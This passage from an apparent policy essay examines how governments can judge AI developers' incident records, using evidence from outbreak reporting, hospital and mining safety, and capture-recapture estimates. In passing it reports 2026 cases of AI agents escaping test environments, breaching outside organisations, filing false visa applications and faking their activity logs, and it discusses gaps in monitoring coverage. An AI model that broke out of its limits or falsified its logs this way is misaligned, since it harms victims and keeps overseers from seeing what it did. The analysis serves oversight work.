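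Milgrom also shows that when a buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's pieces of data, the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better. An official with time to read ten incident records a year should therefore expect to see the ten most favourable to the developer, unless someone other than the developer chooses them.

People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which senders with private information chose whether to reveal it to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. In an earlier version of the study, receivers judged better when they saw how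 often senders with each quality score disclosed it.

That finding suggests an inexpensive way to help foreign officials, who are in the position of the second official in the worked example only if somebody tells them the disclosure rates. Nobody can observe the true rates, but as a substitute an outside body could publish the share of each developer's known incidents that the developer reported first. User reports of the kind Singapore wants to collect would help to calculate this share. It would overstate disclosure by developers whose incidents rarely leave a trace outside the company, so it would work best for comparing companies whose models do similar work.

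### Countries that reported outbreaks

The best-documented cases of honest reporting harming the country that reports come from infectious disease. Under international health rules, countries are supposed to report outbreaks early, and in return other countries are supposed to limit the restrictions they place on travel and trade. Governments have often broken this bargain. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* reports that 96 countries had introduced some border measure by 3 April 2020.

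On 25 November 2021, South African scientists reported a new variant of the coronavirus, soon named Omicron. Britain banned travel from South Africa and some of its neighbours within two days, and other countries, including the United States and Israel, soon followed. The World Health Organization (WHO) had urged governments to wait for data, and The Washington Times (2021) reported a warning from WHO officials that bans could deter countries from reporting future variants. Two South African tourism associations surveyed their members and counted 1.5 million cancellations in the first 48 hours. According to *Omicron*, an academic article on the episode, Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant strain there.

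South Africa's foreign minister, Naledi Pandor, said she respected every country's right to take precautions, but her ministry's statement, *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (DIRCO, 2021), described the travel bans as "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". It added that other countries had found new variants in people with no recent links to southern Africa, and that the reaction to those countries had been starkly different.

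Most governments that imposed travel bans were probably trying to keep a virus out, not to punish anyone. In *Travel restrictions and variants of concern*, a comment by global health lawyers, Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2022) accept that travel restrictions can be lawful if they follow the scientific evidence and no milder measure is feasible. They object that many governments acted reflexively, for domestic political reasons, although the variant had already spread well beyond the targeted countries. Even a ban meant as a precaution can harm the reporting country as much as one meant as a punishment.

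Britain had already banned flights from South Africa in December 2020, after South African scientists detected the Beta variant, and that restriction lasted 291 days. South African scientists still reported Omicron. So the risk of being penalized does not always stop people from reporting, at least when researchers with their own reasons to publish make the discovery. Inside an AI company, the people who find an incident seldom decide alone whether to announce it.

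Statistical evidence on whole countries suggests more clearly that the risk of penalties discourages reporting. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) studied meningitis reports to the WHO from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford, and reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was endemic. A country that reported cases therefore risked making the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. The incentive reversed in 1996, when the WHO and its partners began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show a serious outbreak.

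The number of countries reporting any meningitis peaked in 1987 and then fell sharply. The researchers estimate that a further 5 per cent of the countries stopped reporting in each year of the Saudi requirement, and that about 6 per cent more reported in each year after the vaccine scheme began. Reporting of measles, which neither policy covered, did not follow this pattern. When the researchers used measles as a control, the fall in meningitis reports became smaller and only weakly significant, while the later rise remained robust.

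The countries that stopped reporting were mostly outside the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a long history of large epidemics. A country in the belt could not credibly claim to have no meningitis, but one outside it with a few hundred cases could stop reporting and pass for healthy. Dye's argument predicts this pattern, since cases are easy to hide only where having none is plausible. Because the countries that stopped reporting had few cases, the total number reported barely changed. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect, and the WHO also standardised its reporting method at about the time the vaccines arrived. But a better method should have helped most inside the belt, and reporting rose more outside it.

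A frontier AI developer is more like a country outside the belt. Serious incidents are still rare enough that a year without any is believable, so a company that stops reporting loses little credibility.

### The European investigations

The closest case in AI so far began after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches in July 2026. By 1 August the European Commission was discussing cybersecurity with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October its AI Office, dissatisfied with what the companies had volunteered, sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

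Bloomberg says the Commission is planning formal investigations, but these might slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers models that escape from tests, because it exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

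A developer watching this might conclude that it is safer to say nothing, because the Commission would not know to ask about a similar breach that the developer kept quiet. But there are good reasons not to treat the investigations simply as a penalty for honesty. The breaches were real, and they happened to organisations that had not agreed to be part of a test. The Commission also wanted to know whether any victims were in the EU, which a regulator can hardly leave to the company to decide. Its other questions concern security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, which a reader would need to check before giving either company credit for its candour.

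OpenAI could have hidden only its part in the incident, because Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Anthropic found its breaches by reviewing its own transcripts, so its case is the better test of whether Europe punishes companies for investigating themselves.

The outcome of a case will matter more than its opening. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fine for a breach is €100 million and that one hidden breach in five comes to light. Hiding a breach then costs €20 million on average, so a company that thinks only about fines will report a breach only if the fine after a report is below €20 million. The Commission could make reporting less expensive than hiding by giving companies that come forward a discount of more than 80 per cent, or by keeping the €100 million fine for reported breaches and charging more than €500 million for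 hidden ones. If it fines reported and hidden breaches alike, companies that report will pay more on average than those that hide breaches, whatever the Commission intends.

### Protecting companies that report

A company that reports an incident has more to fear from lawsuits than from fines. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and private plaintiffs can use a company's own account of a failure against it. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this legal risk is the main reason companies share so little. He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared pool of incident data, but eight years later few have.

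A plaintiff in an American damages case has to prove harm, and can demand in court the records a company keeps of harms its products have caused. The companies best able to explain AI failures are therefore the most reluctant to write them down. McGregor thinks this legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar suits awaited the result, and courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective.

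McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This may well make products safer, since an engineer can add a required network limit without knowing why it was missing. But the resulting document is close to useless to a foreign official, because it gives the corrective action without the failure that prompted it, so the official cannot judge whether the change fits the cause.

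People are rarely candid in reports that prosecutors can use as evidence, which is the case for separating reporting from liability. McGregor wants AI to adopt aviation's "blameless" approach, and Annex 13 and the FAA's waiver for pilots show how rules can separate reporting from liability.

The usual proposal for AI is a safe harbour, which GovAI recommends testing. It could protect either the report or the conduct the report describes. If it protects only the report, a plaintiff cannot use the document in court but may still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Victims keep their claims, and the company still has a reason to prevent harm. But plaintiffs who learn that an incident occurred know which logs to ask for, so companies may see little benefit in the protection. If it protects the conduct, the company avoids the fine or lawsuit altogether, and the people it harmed bear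 the loss.

The FAA's waiver for pilots is also a misleading precedent for giving AI developers conduct immunity. The waiver protects an individual but not the airline. An AI developer is a large company that chose how to set up its tests, and it can treat immunity as a cheaper alternative to fixing them. A safe harbour for companies would need at least the limits that pilots face: a short reporting deadline and no protection for deliberate acts, criminal acts or repeats of the same failure.

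Even a well-designed safe harbour weakens a report as evidence of care. Suppose that it raised the disclosure rate in the worked example from 60 to 90 per cent for careful developers and from 10 to 40 per cent for careless ones. The official would receive 51 reports a year instead of 24, but only 27 would come from careful developers. A report would then put the estimated chance that its developer is careful at 53 per cent, barely different from the estimate before the report. Officials would have more reports to learn from, but they would have to judge developers by what the reports contain, because the mere fact of reporting would barely distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

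### Pooling records without names

Another way to protect reporters is to remove their names and combine their records, as NASA does for pilots and the Shared AI Findings Exchange proposes for companies. Others can then learn from the incidents without being able to identify and punish the company that reported them.

Anonymous records provide almost no reassurance, because an official who reads that some developer took four months to notice an escape cannot think better or worse of any particular company. A careless company that contributes nothing also benefits from the pool's good reputation. Anonymity would be hard to keep as well, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas hundreds of thousands of pilots fly. Readers would recognize the developer in an unnamed record of agents that broke out through a software package service and attacked a model-hosting company.

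Pooling incident records works better for a country's reputation than for a company's. An American agency could tell other governments how many incidents its developers had reported, how long they took to notice them and how many they had fixed, without naming any developer. Those governments would learn something about American supervision as a whole, provided the agency had checked the figures and enough companies had contributed to keep each company anonymous.

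### Making concealment costly

Penalties for concealment make silence riskier but don't change the drawbacks of reporting. They also bring readers closer to the conditions under which silence is a bad sign. California's SB 53 already carries penalties, but it covers so few events that almost no one has had a duty to report.

Penalties for leaving out incidents work only if somebody can discover what the company omitted. The WHO faced this problem with governments, and its revised health regulations let it respond to an outbreak without waiting for the affected country's official notice. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, a 2012 article on animal-borne diseases, says that unofficial reports had prompted most of the WHO's recent investigations. A government gains less by hiding an outbreak that the press will soon report. The article also says that rumours lack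 the detail a good response needs, and that false ones can lead to unwarranted sanctions. Rumours of AI incidents can similarly come from victims, cloud providers and employees, and the confidential channels promised in the Paris Call could strengthen reporting by employees. Outsiders would still depend mostly on employees to learn of failures caught inside a laboratory.

The greater danger is that a penalty for hiding incidents gives developers a reason not to find them. A developer can't conceal what it never noticed, so one that fears the penalty can keep fewer logs and read fewer of them. In the worked example, the careful developers would then start to resemble the careless ones. A law against concealment therefore also needs to require developers to look for incidents, for example by setting which logs they must keep and how soon they must review them.

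No court can penalize a state for hiding an AI incident from another state. The European Commission can fine an American company that fails to report an incident, because the company sells in Europe, but China has no such power over the United States. A government that catches another hiding an incident can only trust it less and say so.

### Exchanging records at the same time

South Africa was singled out because it reported first. If two governments agreed to exchange a year's records on the same day, in the same format, neither would be the only one showing failures, and officials on each side could compare the two files. Access to the other side's records would also reward each government for contributing, as subsidised vaccine rewarded countries that reported meningitis.

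Neither government could tell how much the other had left out, so each would be tempted to share little while receiving the other's full records. Repeated exchanges might help. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023), a brief conference abstract, describes a model in which a country reports outbreaks more truthfully in repeated dealings than in a single one. The likely reason is that a country caught hiding something risks losing future exchanges.

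Exchanging records can also backfire. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) analysed several parties who inform one reader. Under some conditions, if hiding information is costly, each party reveals more when the others do. If revealing it is costly, each reveals less when the others reveal more, and an additional source can leave the reader worse off. The model concerns parties who know about the same matter, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, so it only loosely fits two governments that each describe their own companies. Still, it suggests that a government should make concealment costly at home before it relies on an exchange to encourage candour abroad.

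### Confidential readers

Governments could also restrict who reads the records, as the nuclear agencies do with their incident database. Confidentiality would prevent the harm that journalists, plaintiffs, competitors and attackers could do to those who report AI incidents. If the truth about hidden incidents sometimes came out, a specialist who reads many reports would also get the repeated feedback that made volunteers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiments more sceptical of silence.

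Confidentiality would not protect a developer from the people who read its records. If a reader works for a foreign regulator that can fine the developer, or for a government that might restrict its products, the developer has the most to fear from that reader. Confidentiality would work better if the readers had no such power and their agencies had agreed in advance not to pass the records to agencies that do. Such a promise is hard to enforce across a border, and a single leak could stop developers from contributing records.

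An official who reads another country's incident records in confidence and is reassured by them still has to persuade ministers, who cannot see the records and may have just read about an agent attack in the news. The official can say that the developer found the problem in two days and fixed it, but the minister has to take that on trust. The public in both countries would know only about the failures that became news, so the incidents a developer handled well would do little for its reputation.

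## What in a record shows that a developer learns from its failures?

Hospital researchers have good evidence that openness produces more incident reports, but much less evidence that hospitals with more reports have fewer deaths. Since the 1990s, they have compared the number of reports with independent measures of staff behavior and patient outcomes, testing versions of the theory that more reports mean an organization is looking harder for failures. An official might apply the same theory to AI developers when reviewing another country's incident records.

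### Reports and safety in hospitals

Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her results, published in 1996. Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential written reports, and they found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days. Edmondson separately surveyed the 289 staff, and 159 replied. The units whose staff rated their nurse manager most highly had the most detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

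How the investigators learned of each error helps to explain this. The manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, which could be chance, with errors also found in the charts. Good managers therefore seem to have increased the number of reports more than the number of mistakes. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

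Edmondson studied only eight units, and she wrote that "actual errors are confounded inextricably with detected errors". She could show that open units report more errors, but not that they harm fewer patients.

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) covers all acute hospitals in England over 18 months. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better safety cultures according to a national staff survey, and better risk-management ratings from the body that handles negligence claims against the health service. Death rates, adjusted for the kinds of patients each hospital treats, had no apparent association with reporting. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of the reports from hospitals with high reporting rates, which suggests that staff there were reporting a wider range of problems.

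*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015), the biggest of these studies, tested whether a regulator can use the counts to compare hospitals. It covered 5.9 million reports from 148 English hospital trusts over a decade. In 2011, the year studied most closely, the median trust filed about six reports per hundred admissions. The correlation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate was practically zero (−0.01). Reporting rates also had no significant link with hospital size, staffing levels or patients' ratings of their care.

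Reporting rates correlated weakly with some staff answers about their hospitals. Trusts filed more reports where staff said that the hospital encouraged reporting (0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) and gave feedback on changes (0.20). They filed fewer where staff said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Reporting rates had no significant link with whether staff had recently seen an incident, but they did with whether staff had reported one. We would expect this pattern if the number of reports depended more on willingness to report than on how much goes wrong.

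The tables in Howell and colleagues' study don't support the statement in their abstract that hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims. The correlation is weak enough to be chance, and it is weaker still after they adjust for other characteristics of the hospital. Hospitals with more reports of actual harm did have more claims. They conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to assess how safe a hospital is, as England's hospital regulator was doing at the time.

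In all three studies, hospitals with more open cultures reported more, but the two that checked death rates found no benefit there. One possible reason is that death rates are a poor measure of safety, since most hospital deaths have nothing to do with mistakes. Another is that hospitals collect reports without doing much about them. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, a journal commentary, counts more than four million reports in the English system and finds a lack of evidence that care has become safer. A foreign official can therefore take a high number of reports as a modest sign of openness, but needs other evidence that anybody learned from them.

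### Airlines, mines and Heinrich's triangle

Airline records also give little evidence that more reported incidents mean more danger. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compares major American jet airlines between 1990 and early 1996. Airlines with more non-fatal incidents and accidents per flight had a slightly lower risk of passenger death. The correlation with that risk was −0.10 for incidents alone and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents.

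These correlations are too weak to show that incidents are a good sign, because there were few airlines and very few fatal crashes. USAir's death risk went from about a fifth of its main competitors' in the decade before 1987 to about five times theirs in 1987–1996, a reversal that Barnett and Wang think was probably chance. The trend over time is clearer. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at the major domestic airlines doubled, while the risk to passengers fell by two-thirds.

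Many safety managers have assumed that small failures predict large ones. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, examined about 50,000 incidents and concluded that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses for every major injury, a ratio he drew as a triangle. Later writers inferred from his work that the proportions are roughly constant and that small and large accidents have the same causes. If both were true of AI, an official could estimate the risk of a catastrophe from a developer's near misses.

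Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, set out the objections to the triangle. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, argued that deaths and severe injuries often come without warning from milder events. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio. Researchers who compared the causes of minor and severe accidents have disagreed about whether they are similar.

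Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on 27,466 American mines from 2000 to 2012, to see whether a mine's milder incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) later explained the results for the industry. Each additional near miss was associated with an 8 per cent higher chance of a fatal accident. Much of this was because larger mines have more incidents of every kind. After allowing for hours worked, the increase was 2 per cent, which was still statistically significant. On the same basis, a permanently disabling injury was associated with a 37 per cent higher chance, but injuries of intermediate severity made no significant difference. The neat triangle appeared only when the researchers grouped mines by the number of working days lost to injuries.

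The mines' near misses also mostly involved different hazards from their deaths. Roof falls made up 73 per cent of the near misses and under 9 per cent of the deaths. Powered haulage (vehicles and conveyors) caused 29 per cent of the deaths but less than half a per cent of the near misses. American rules require mines to report an unplanned roof fall even if nobody is hurt, but the list of reportable events does not include a vehicle narrowly missing a worker. An AI developer's file could be skewed in the same way. Hundreds of records of blocked web requests would be little help in estimating the chance that an agent escapes from the company's network.

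Near misses predicted deaths in the mining study, but incidents did not predict deaths in the airline study. A likely reason is that mines must report a fixed list of conspicuous events, so their counts follow what happened more closely. Where people have more choice about what to report, the count partly reflects how willing they are to do so. The mining study also had far more deaths to analyze.

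In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) studied culture directly in American nuclear power operations. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite the study as evidence that safety performance improves with safety culture. This gives a foreign government some reason to care about a developer's safety culture, but it doesn't make a count of reports a good measure of that culture.

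### Better evidence than the count

In *AI near misses*, an August 2026 opinion article in Independent Australia, Gleb Tsipursky wants near-miss records to be open enough for readers to learn what failed, who spotted it, who responded and whether the remedy worked. The last three are much better evidence of safety culture than the total number of near misses. The table shows how a reader could measure each of them and how a developer could fake it to look careful.

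| Feature | How to measure it | How a developer could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the developer's own checks | Share of serious events that staff or monitoring software found before an outsider complained | Add many trivial events that a filter blocked automatically |
| Speed | Time from event to discovery, and from discovery to report | Never search old logs, so that only quick discoveries appear |
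| Depth of cause analysis | Whether it explains why the safeguards and the monitoring failed, as well as what the model did | Write a fluent analysis that blames the model or a junior employee |
| Corrective actions | Share completed by the promised date and checked by somebody else | Promise only easy changes |
| Recurrence | Repeats of the same failure after the fix, relative to the amount of activity | Classify the repeat as a new kind of failure |
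| Embarrassment | Number of events that outsiders could not have discovered and that reflect badly on managers | Admit small faults and leave out a large one |

A reader should calculate the share of incidents that a developer found itself separately for each level of severity. Suppose a developer shares 200 records. In 190 of them its software blocked a harmless request, and the other ten are serious incidents, eight of which outsiders found first. The developer can truthfully say that it found 96 per cent of its incidents itself, but it found only 20 per cent of the serious ones. On this measure, the Hugging Face breach would count against OpenAI, because the victim raised the alarm, while the false visa applications would count in Anthropic's favour, because its reviewers found them.

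Speed of discovery is harder to interpret, because careful developers can look slow. Anthropic took about four months to find its first visa application, and found it only by rereading old transcripts. A company that never reread its logs would have missed that case, and its average time to discovery might be a few hours. A reader can partly correct for this by sorting incidents by the date they happened and checking whether the totals for past months change in later reports. If a developer listed three incidents for May in its June report and seven by December, it kept looking for May incidents after June.

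The time from discovery to report is less open to this problem, and it measures disclosure rather than detection. A developer may find an incident in a day and spend six weeks deciding what to say about it. Part of that time goes to legal review and part to investigation, so a dated first notice followed by a fuller report is better evidence than a single late document.

Howell and colleagues suspect that the free text is the most valuable part of English hospital reports, and suggest that hospitals concentrate on recording why incidents occur rather than how often. A shallow analysis of an AI incident would stop at the finding that the model did something its instructions did not authorise. Anthropic's October account went further and described how training rewards workarounds and how the test network lacked limits. A full analysis of the visa case would also explain why nobody noticed the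 May application at the time. A language model can write a polished root-cause analysis in seconds, so readers should give no credit for polish and look instead for details that somebody could check against logs, such as times, settings and the names of the teams that approved them.

A corrective action in a record is better evidence that a developer learns from its failures if later records could contradict it and someone checks that it was carried out. Anthropic said that it had switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations. If an agent in one of those evaluations later reached a live website, the change had failed or lapsed. A promise to "strengthen oversight" would be hard to contradict in that way. Checking matters as much as wording, which is why GovAI wants follow-up checks. Before the Chernobyl accident, the chief designer had promised restrictions on raising the control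 rods. A list of such promises would have looked reassuring without showing which ones the plants had carried out.

The most direct test of learning is whether failures recur, and airline researchers have used a version of it. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used American data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines became safer after different kinds of event. They compared each airline with its own past, so lasting differences between airlines did not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

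Most companies would change their practice after an incident that nearly made headlines. A costly change after an event that looked harmless, such as an agent that left its test environment and did nothing outside it, is much stronger evidence that an AI developer learns from its failures. It also takes time to tell whether a fix has stopped a failure from recurring. If the failure happened twice a year before the fix, a year without one could easily be luck, or the developer may have stopped running the test that produced it.

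A report that embarrasses the developer that wrote it is good evidence of learning, because a company that cared mainly about its image would have left the report out. But it matters who is embarrassed. In Vienna in 1986, Soviet scientists were frank about the Chernobyl operators' mistakes but silent about the design of the control rods, for which the designers and the state were responsible. An AI developer would be doing the same if it described an engineer's bad configuration file frankly but left out a manager's decision to skip a review before a launch. Reports that criticise the people who approved them, or correct the company's earlier account, are harder to explain as public relations.

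The variety of the reports also matters. Hutchinson and colleagues found that slips and falls, which are hard to overlook, made up a larger share of reports at hospitals with few reports. A developer whose file contains only breaches that outsiders noticed probably has other failures it has not found or has not shared.

### A developer cannot report what it does not monitor

All of these features describe incidents that somebody noticed. The share of a developer's incidents that reaches a foreign reader depends on how many the developer notices and how many of those it reports. How many it notices depends on how much of the company's activity anyone monitors.

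A developer that reports its incidents more honestly can still have a less complete record if it monitors less of its agents' work. Suppose one developer monitors 70 per cent of the hours its agents work, its monitors catch 60 per cent of the incidents in those hours, and it reports 90 per cent of what they catch. About 38 per cent of its incidents reach the reader. A second developer has equally good monitors and reports everything they catch, but it monitors only 20 per cent of the hours, so only 12 per cent of its incidents reach the reader.

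The missing incidents are probably not typical. Companies usually monitor customer products more closely than their own experiments, and the models that escaped in 2026 did so during internal tests. Incidents during training are also likely to be missed, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, involves enormous numbers of attempts. In 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models after outside testing had found gaps.

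A record would be much easier to judge if the developer attached a statement of which kinds of activity it logs, what share of the logs software or people read, how long it keeps them, and when any of this changed. The dates matter because better monitoring leads to more recorded incidents. English hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, while they were still joining the national system, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. That increase does not show that hospitals became 16 times more dangerous. If an AI developer's count tripled in a quarter, a foreign official would want to know whether the developer had switched on a new monitor.

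Outsiders can also test the monitors. They could plant 50 fake incidents among the logs without telling the staff who read them, and count how many the company flags. If it flags 30, its detection rate for incidents like those is about 60 per cent. That rate may not hold for other incidents, because a developer that helped to choose the planted ones could pick easy ones, and even honest testers can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

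### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A reader without access to a developer's systems can estimate how complete its record is by comparing it with an independently compiled list. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see how many have marks.

Suppose a developer discloses 40 incidents in a year. Journalists, victims and researchers, working without the developer's list, find 20. Eight incidents are on both lists.

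1. The developer disclosed 8 of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or 40 per cent.
2. If those 20 are a fair sample of all the incidents, the developer disclosed about 40 per cent of the total.
3. The 40 that it disclosed are therefore 40 per cent of the total, so the total is about 100.

Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of matches gives an estimate of the total number of incidents, here 40 × 20 ÷ 8 = 100. The lists contain 52 different incidents between them, so about 48 are on neither. Users' reports of the kind Singapore wants to collect could supply the second list.

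The estimate depends heavily on the number of matches, which can vary by chance when it is small. Even if the true total were exactly 100, there could easily be six or ten matches, giving an estimate of 133 or 80. The estimate is therefore rough, but good enough to distinguish a developer that discloses 40 per cent from one that discloses 5 per cent.

A more serious problem is the second step, which assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when some incidents are more conspicuous than others. An incident in which an agent takes down a hospital's website will probably be on both lists, while one in which an agent quietly copies a file may be on neither. The next table gives another invented case, in which the true total is 200.

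| | All incidents | Disclosed by developer | Found by outsiders | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| Obscure | 160 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 20 | 8 |

The two lists have the same totals and overlap as before, so the reader would again estimate 100 incidents and a disclosure rate of 40 per cent, but the true rate is 20 per cent. The developer and the outsiders both found conspicuous incidents more easily, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimated total. When this is the main flaw in the lists, the reader can treat the estimated total as a minimum and the estimated disclosure rate as a maximum.

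Applying the formula separately to the two kinds of incident gives about 41 conspicuous incidents and 128 obscure ones, or 169 in all, which is closer to the truth. But only one obscure incident appeared on both lists, and without it the reader could not have estimated the number of obscure incidents at all.

Other flaws can make the estimate too low or too high. It will be too low if outsiders add incidents to their list after learning of them from the developer's own announcements, because this increases the overlap. It will be too high if journalists ignore incidents the developer has already published, which reduces the overlap, or if the reader fails to recognise that an incident appears on both lists. Such missed matches could be common if developers withhold victims' names, as Anthropic did in October. The two lists must also count incidents in the same way. If one lists the visa applications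 as a single incident and the other as 20, somebody must reconcile them before the formula can be used.

Like Singapore's pilot, the comparison covers only incidents that affect the outside world, so a reader can only guess whether the developer is as candid about the rest.

### Logs, employees and victims

Hospital researchers avoided much of this problem by checking reporting systems against patients' notes. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 study which found that England's reporting system had recorded only 5 per cent of the errors that harmed patients. American inspectors found that hospital reporting systems had captured 14 per cent of the harm to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Both checks used records that staff had made for another purpose, before anyone knew they would be used for checking.

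An AI developer's logs could be used in the same way. Independent reviewers could draw 2,000 agent runs at random from a year's logs, look for incidents, and check how many appear in the developer's record. If they found 25 and the record contained ten of them, the disclosure rate would be about 40 per cent. The rate would cover failures inside the laboratory as well as outside it. Such a review is probably the most informative check available, provided that the logs still exist and the reviewers can recognise a failure.

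Both conditions can fail. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, its September review could not have found the May visa application, so GovAI's proposal that regulators specify which data developers must keep would affect every measure in this section. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their activity logs, so a developer also needs to store records of its agents' actions where the agents cannot reach them. Access can be a problem even when a company cooperates. METR's investigators planned two days at OpenAI's offices and went back twice for more data because the data they first received was limited.

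Employees can report things that are not in the logs, such as a manager telling them to stop looking. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an American advocacy group that is often critical of the nuclear industry, describes plants where workers were afraid to raise problems and severe safety problems followed. These included Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio, where a stuck valve in 1977 had foreshadowed the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the group, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, detected such cultures from staff surveys in which many workers said they were reluctant to raise concerns, and from complaints by workers who had suffered reprisals. The plants' owners had the same evidence but explained it away.

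A foreign official reading only the owners' reports would have learned little of this. Anonymous surveys of staff at AI developers, with the same questions each year, would be an inexpensive addition to the incident records. Like the English surveys, they could ask whether the organisation encourages reports, whether it punishes the people involved, and whether staff hear what changed. Individual complaints need more care, because an employee may have a grievance or know only part of the story. They are most useful as a guide to which logs to read. The regulator's own culture also matters if other governments are to rely on its word. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks surveys of Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff show problems there as well.

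Victims' reports are the only check that a foreign government can make without anyone's permission, because some of the victims will be its own agencies and companies. Their logs show when an agent arrived and what it accessed, so officials can compare them with the developer's dates and description. Australia could do this for the breach of its Medicare statistics portal, although it learned of the breach from OpenAI. The logs can also help test whether a fix worked. If a developer says that it closed a gap on 1 March and the same kind of agent appears in a ministry's logs on 10 March, the ministry has evidence that the fix may not have worked, which no record from the developer would have given it.

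## Can incident records from different countries be compared?

The number of incidents that a country reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × detection rate × disclosure rate

Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as flight hours in aviation or hours of work by AI agents. The detection rate is the share of incidents that developers notice, and the disclosure rate is the share of noticed incidents that they report to foreign officials. Only the number of incidents per unit of exposure measures how safely developers operate, but a foreign official sees that number multiplied by exposure, the detection rate and the disclosure rate.

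The number of reports a country files is a poor measure of how often incidents happen there. In one hypothetical country, agents work 400 million hours a year and have 20 incidents, of which developers notice ten and report six. In another, agents work 100 million hours and have ten incidents, of which developers notice eight and report six. Both countries file six reports, but agents in the second have twice as many incidents per hour worked.

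### A long file and a short one

Suppose that in one year country A reports 120 events from 600 million hours of AI agent use, and country B reports 15 events from 300 million hours. An official in a third country could compare these records in four ways.

| What the official compares | A | B | Which looks safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 15 | B |
| Reports per 100 million hours | 20 | 5 | B |
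| Harmful events reported per 100 million hours | 3.3 | 5 | A |
| Estimated harmful events per 100 million hours | 3.7 | 10 | A |

The order reverses in the third row because 100 of A's reports describe near misses, which B does not record. Without them, A has 20 harmful events and B has 15. The last row allows for events that never reach the official. If A discloses 90 per cent of its harmful events and B discloses half, A had about 22 and B had 30.

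An official will rarely know either country's disclosure rate, although comparing each file with a list compiled by outsiders gives a rough estimate. To rank the countries, the official needs only the ratio of the two rates. A's rate of harmful events is lower than B's as long as A's disclosure rate is more than two-thirds of B's. An official who is fairly sure that A is at least as candid as B can therefore rank them without knowing how much either has left out.

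Chance is harder to rule out, because the figures in the third row come from only 20 and 15 events. If agents in both countries had harmful events at the same rate, a gap that wide would appear about one year in four. Several years of records would help, as long as neither country changed its rules or monitoring during that time.

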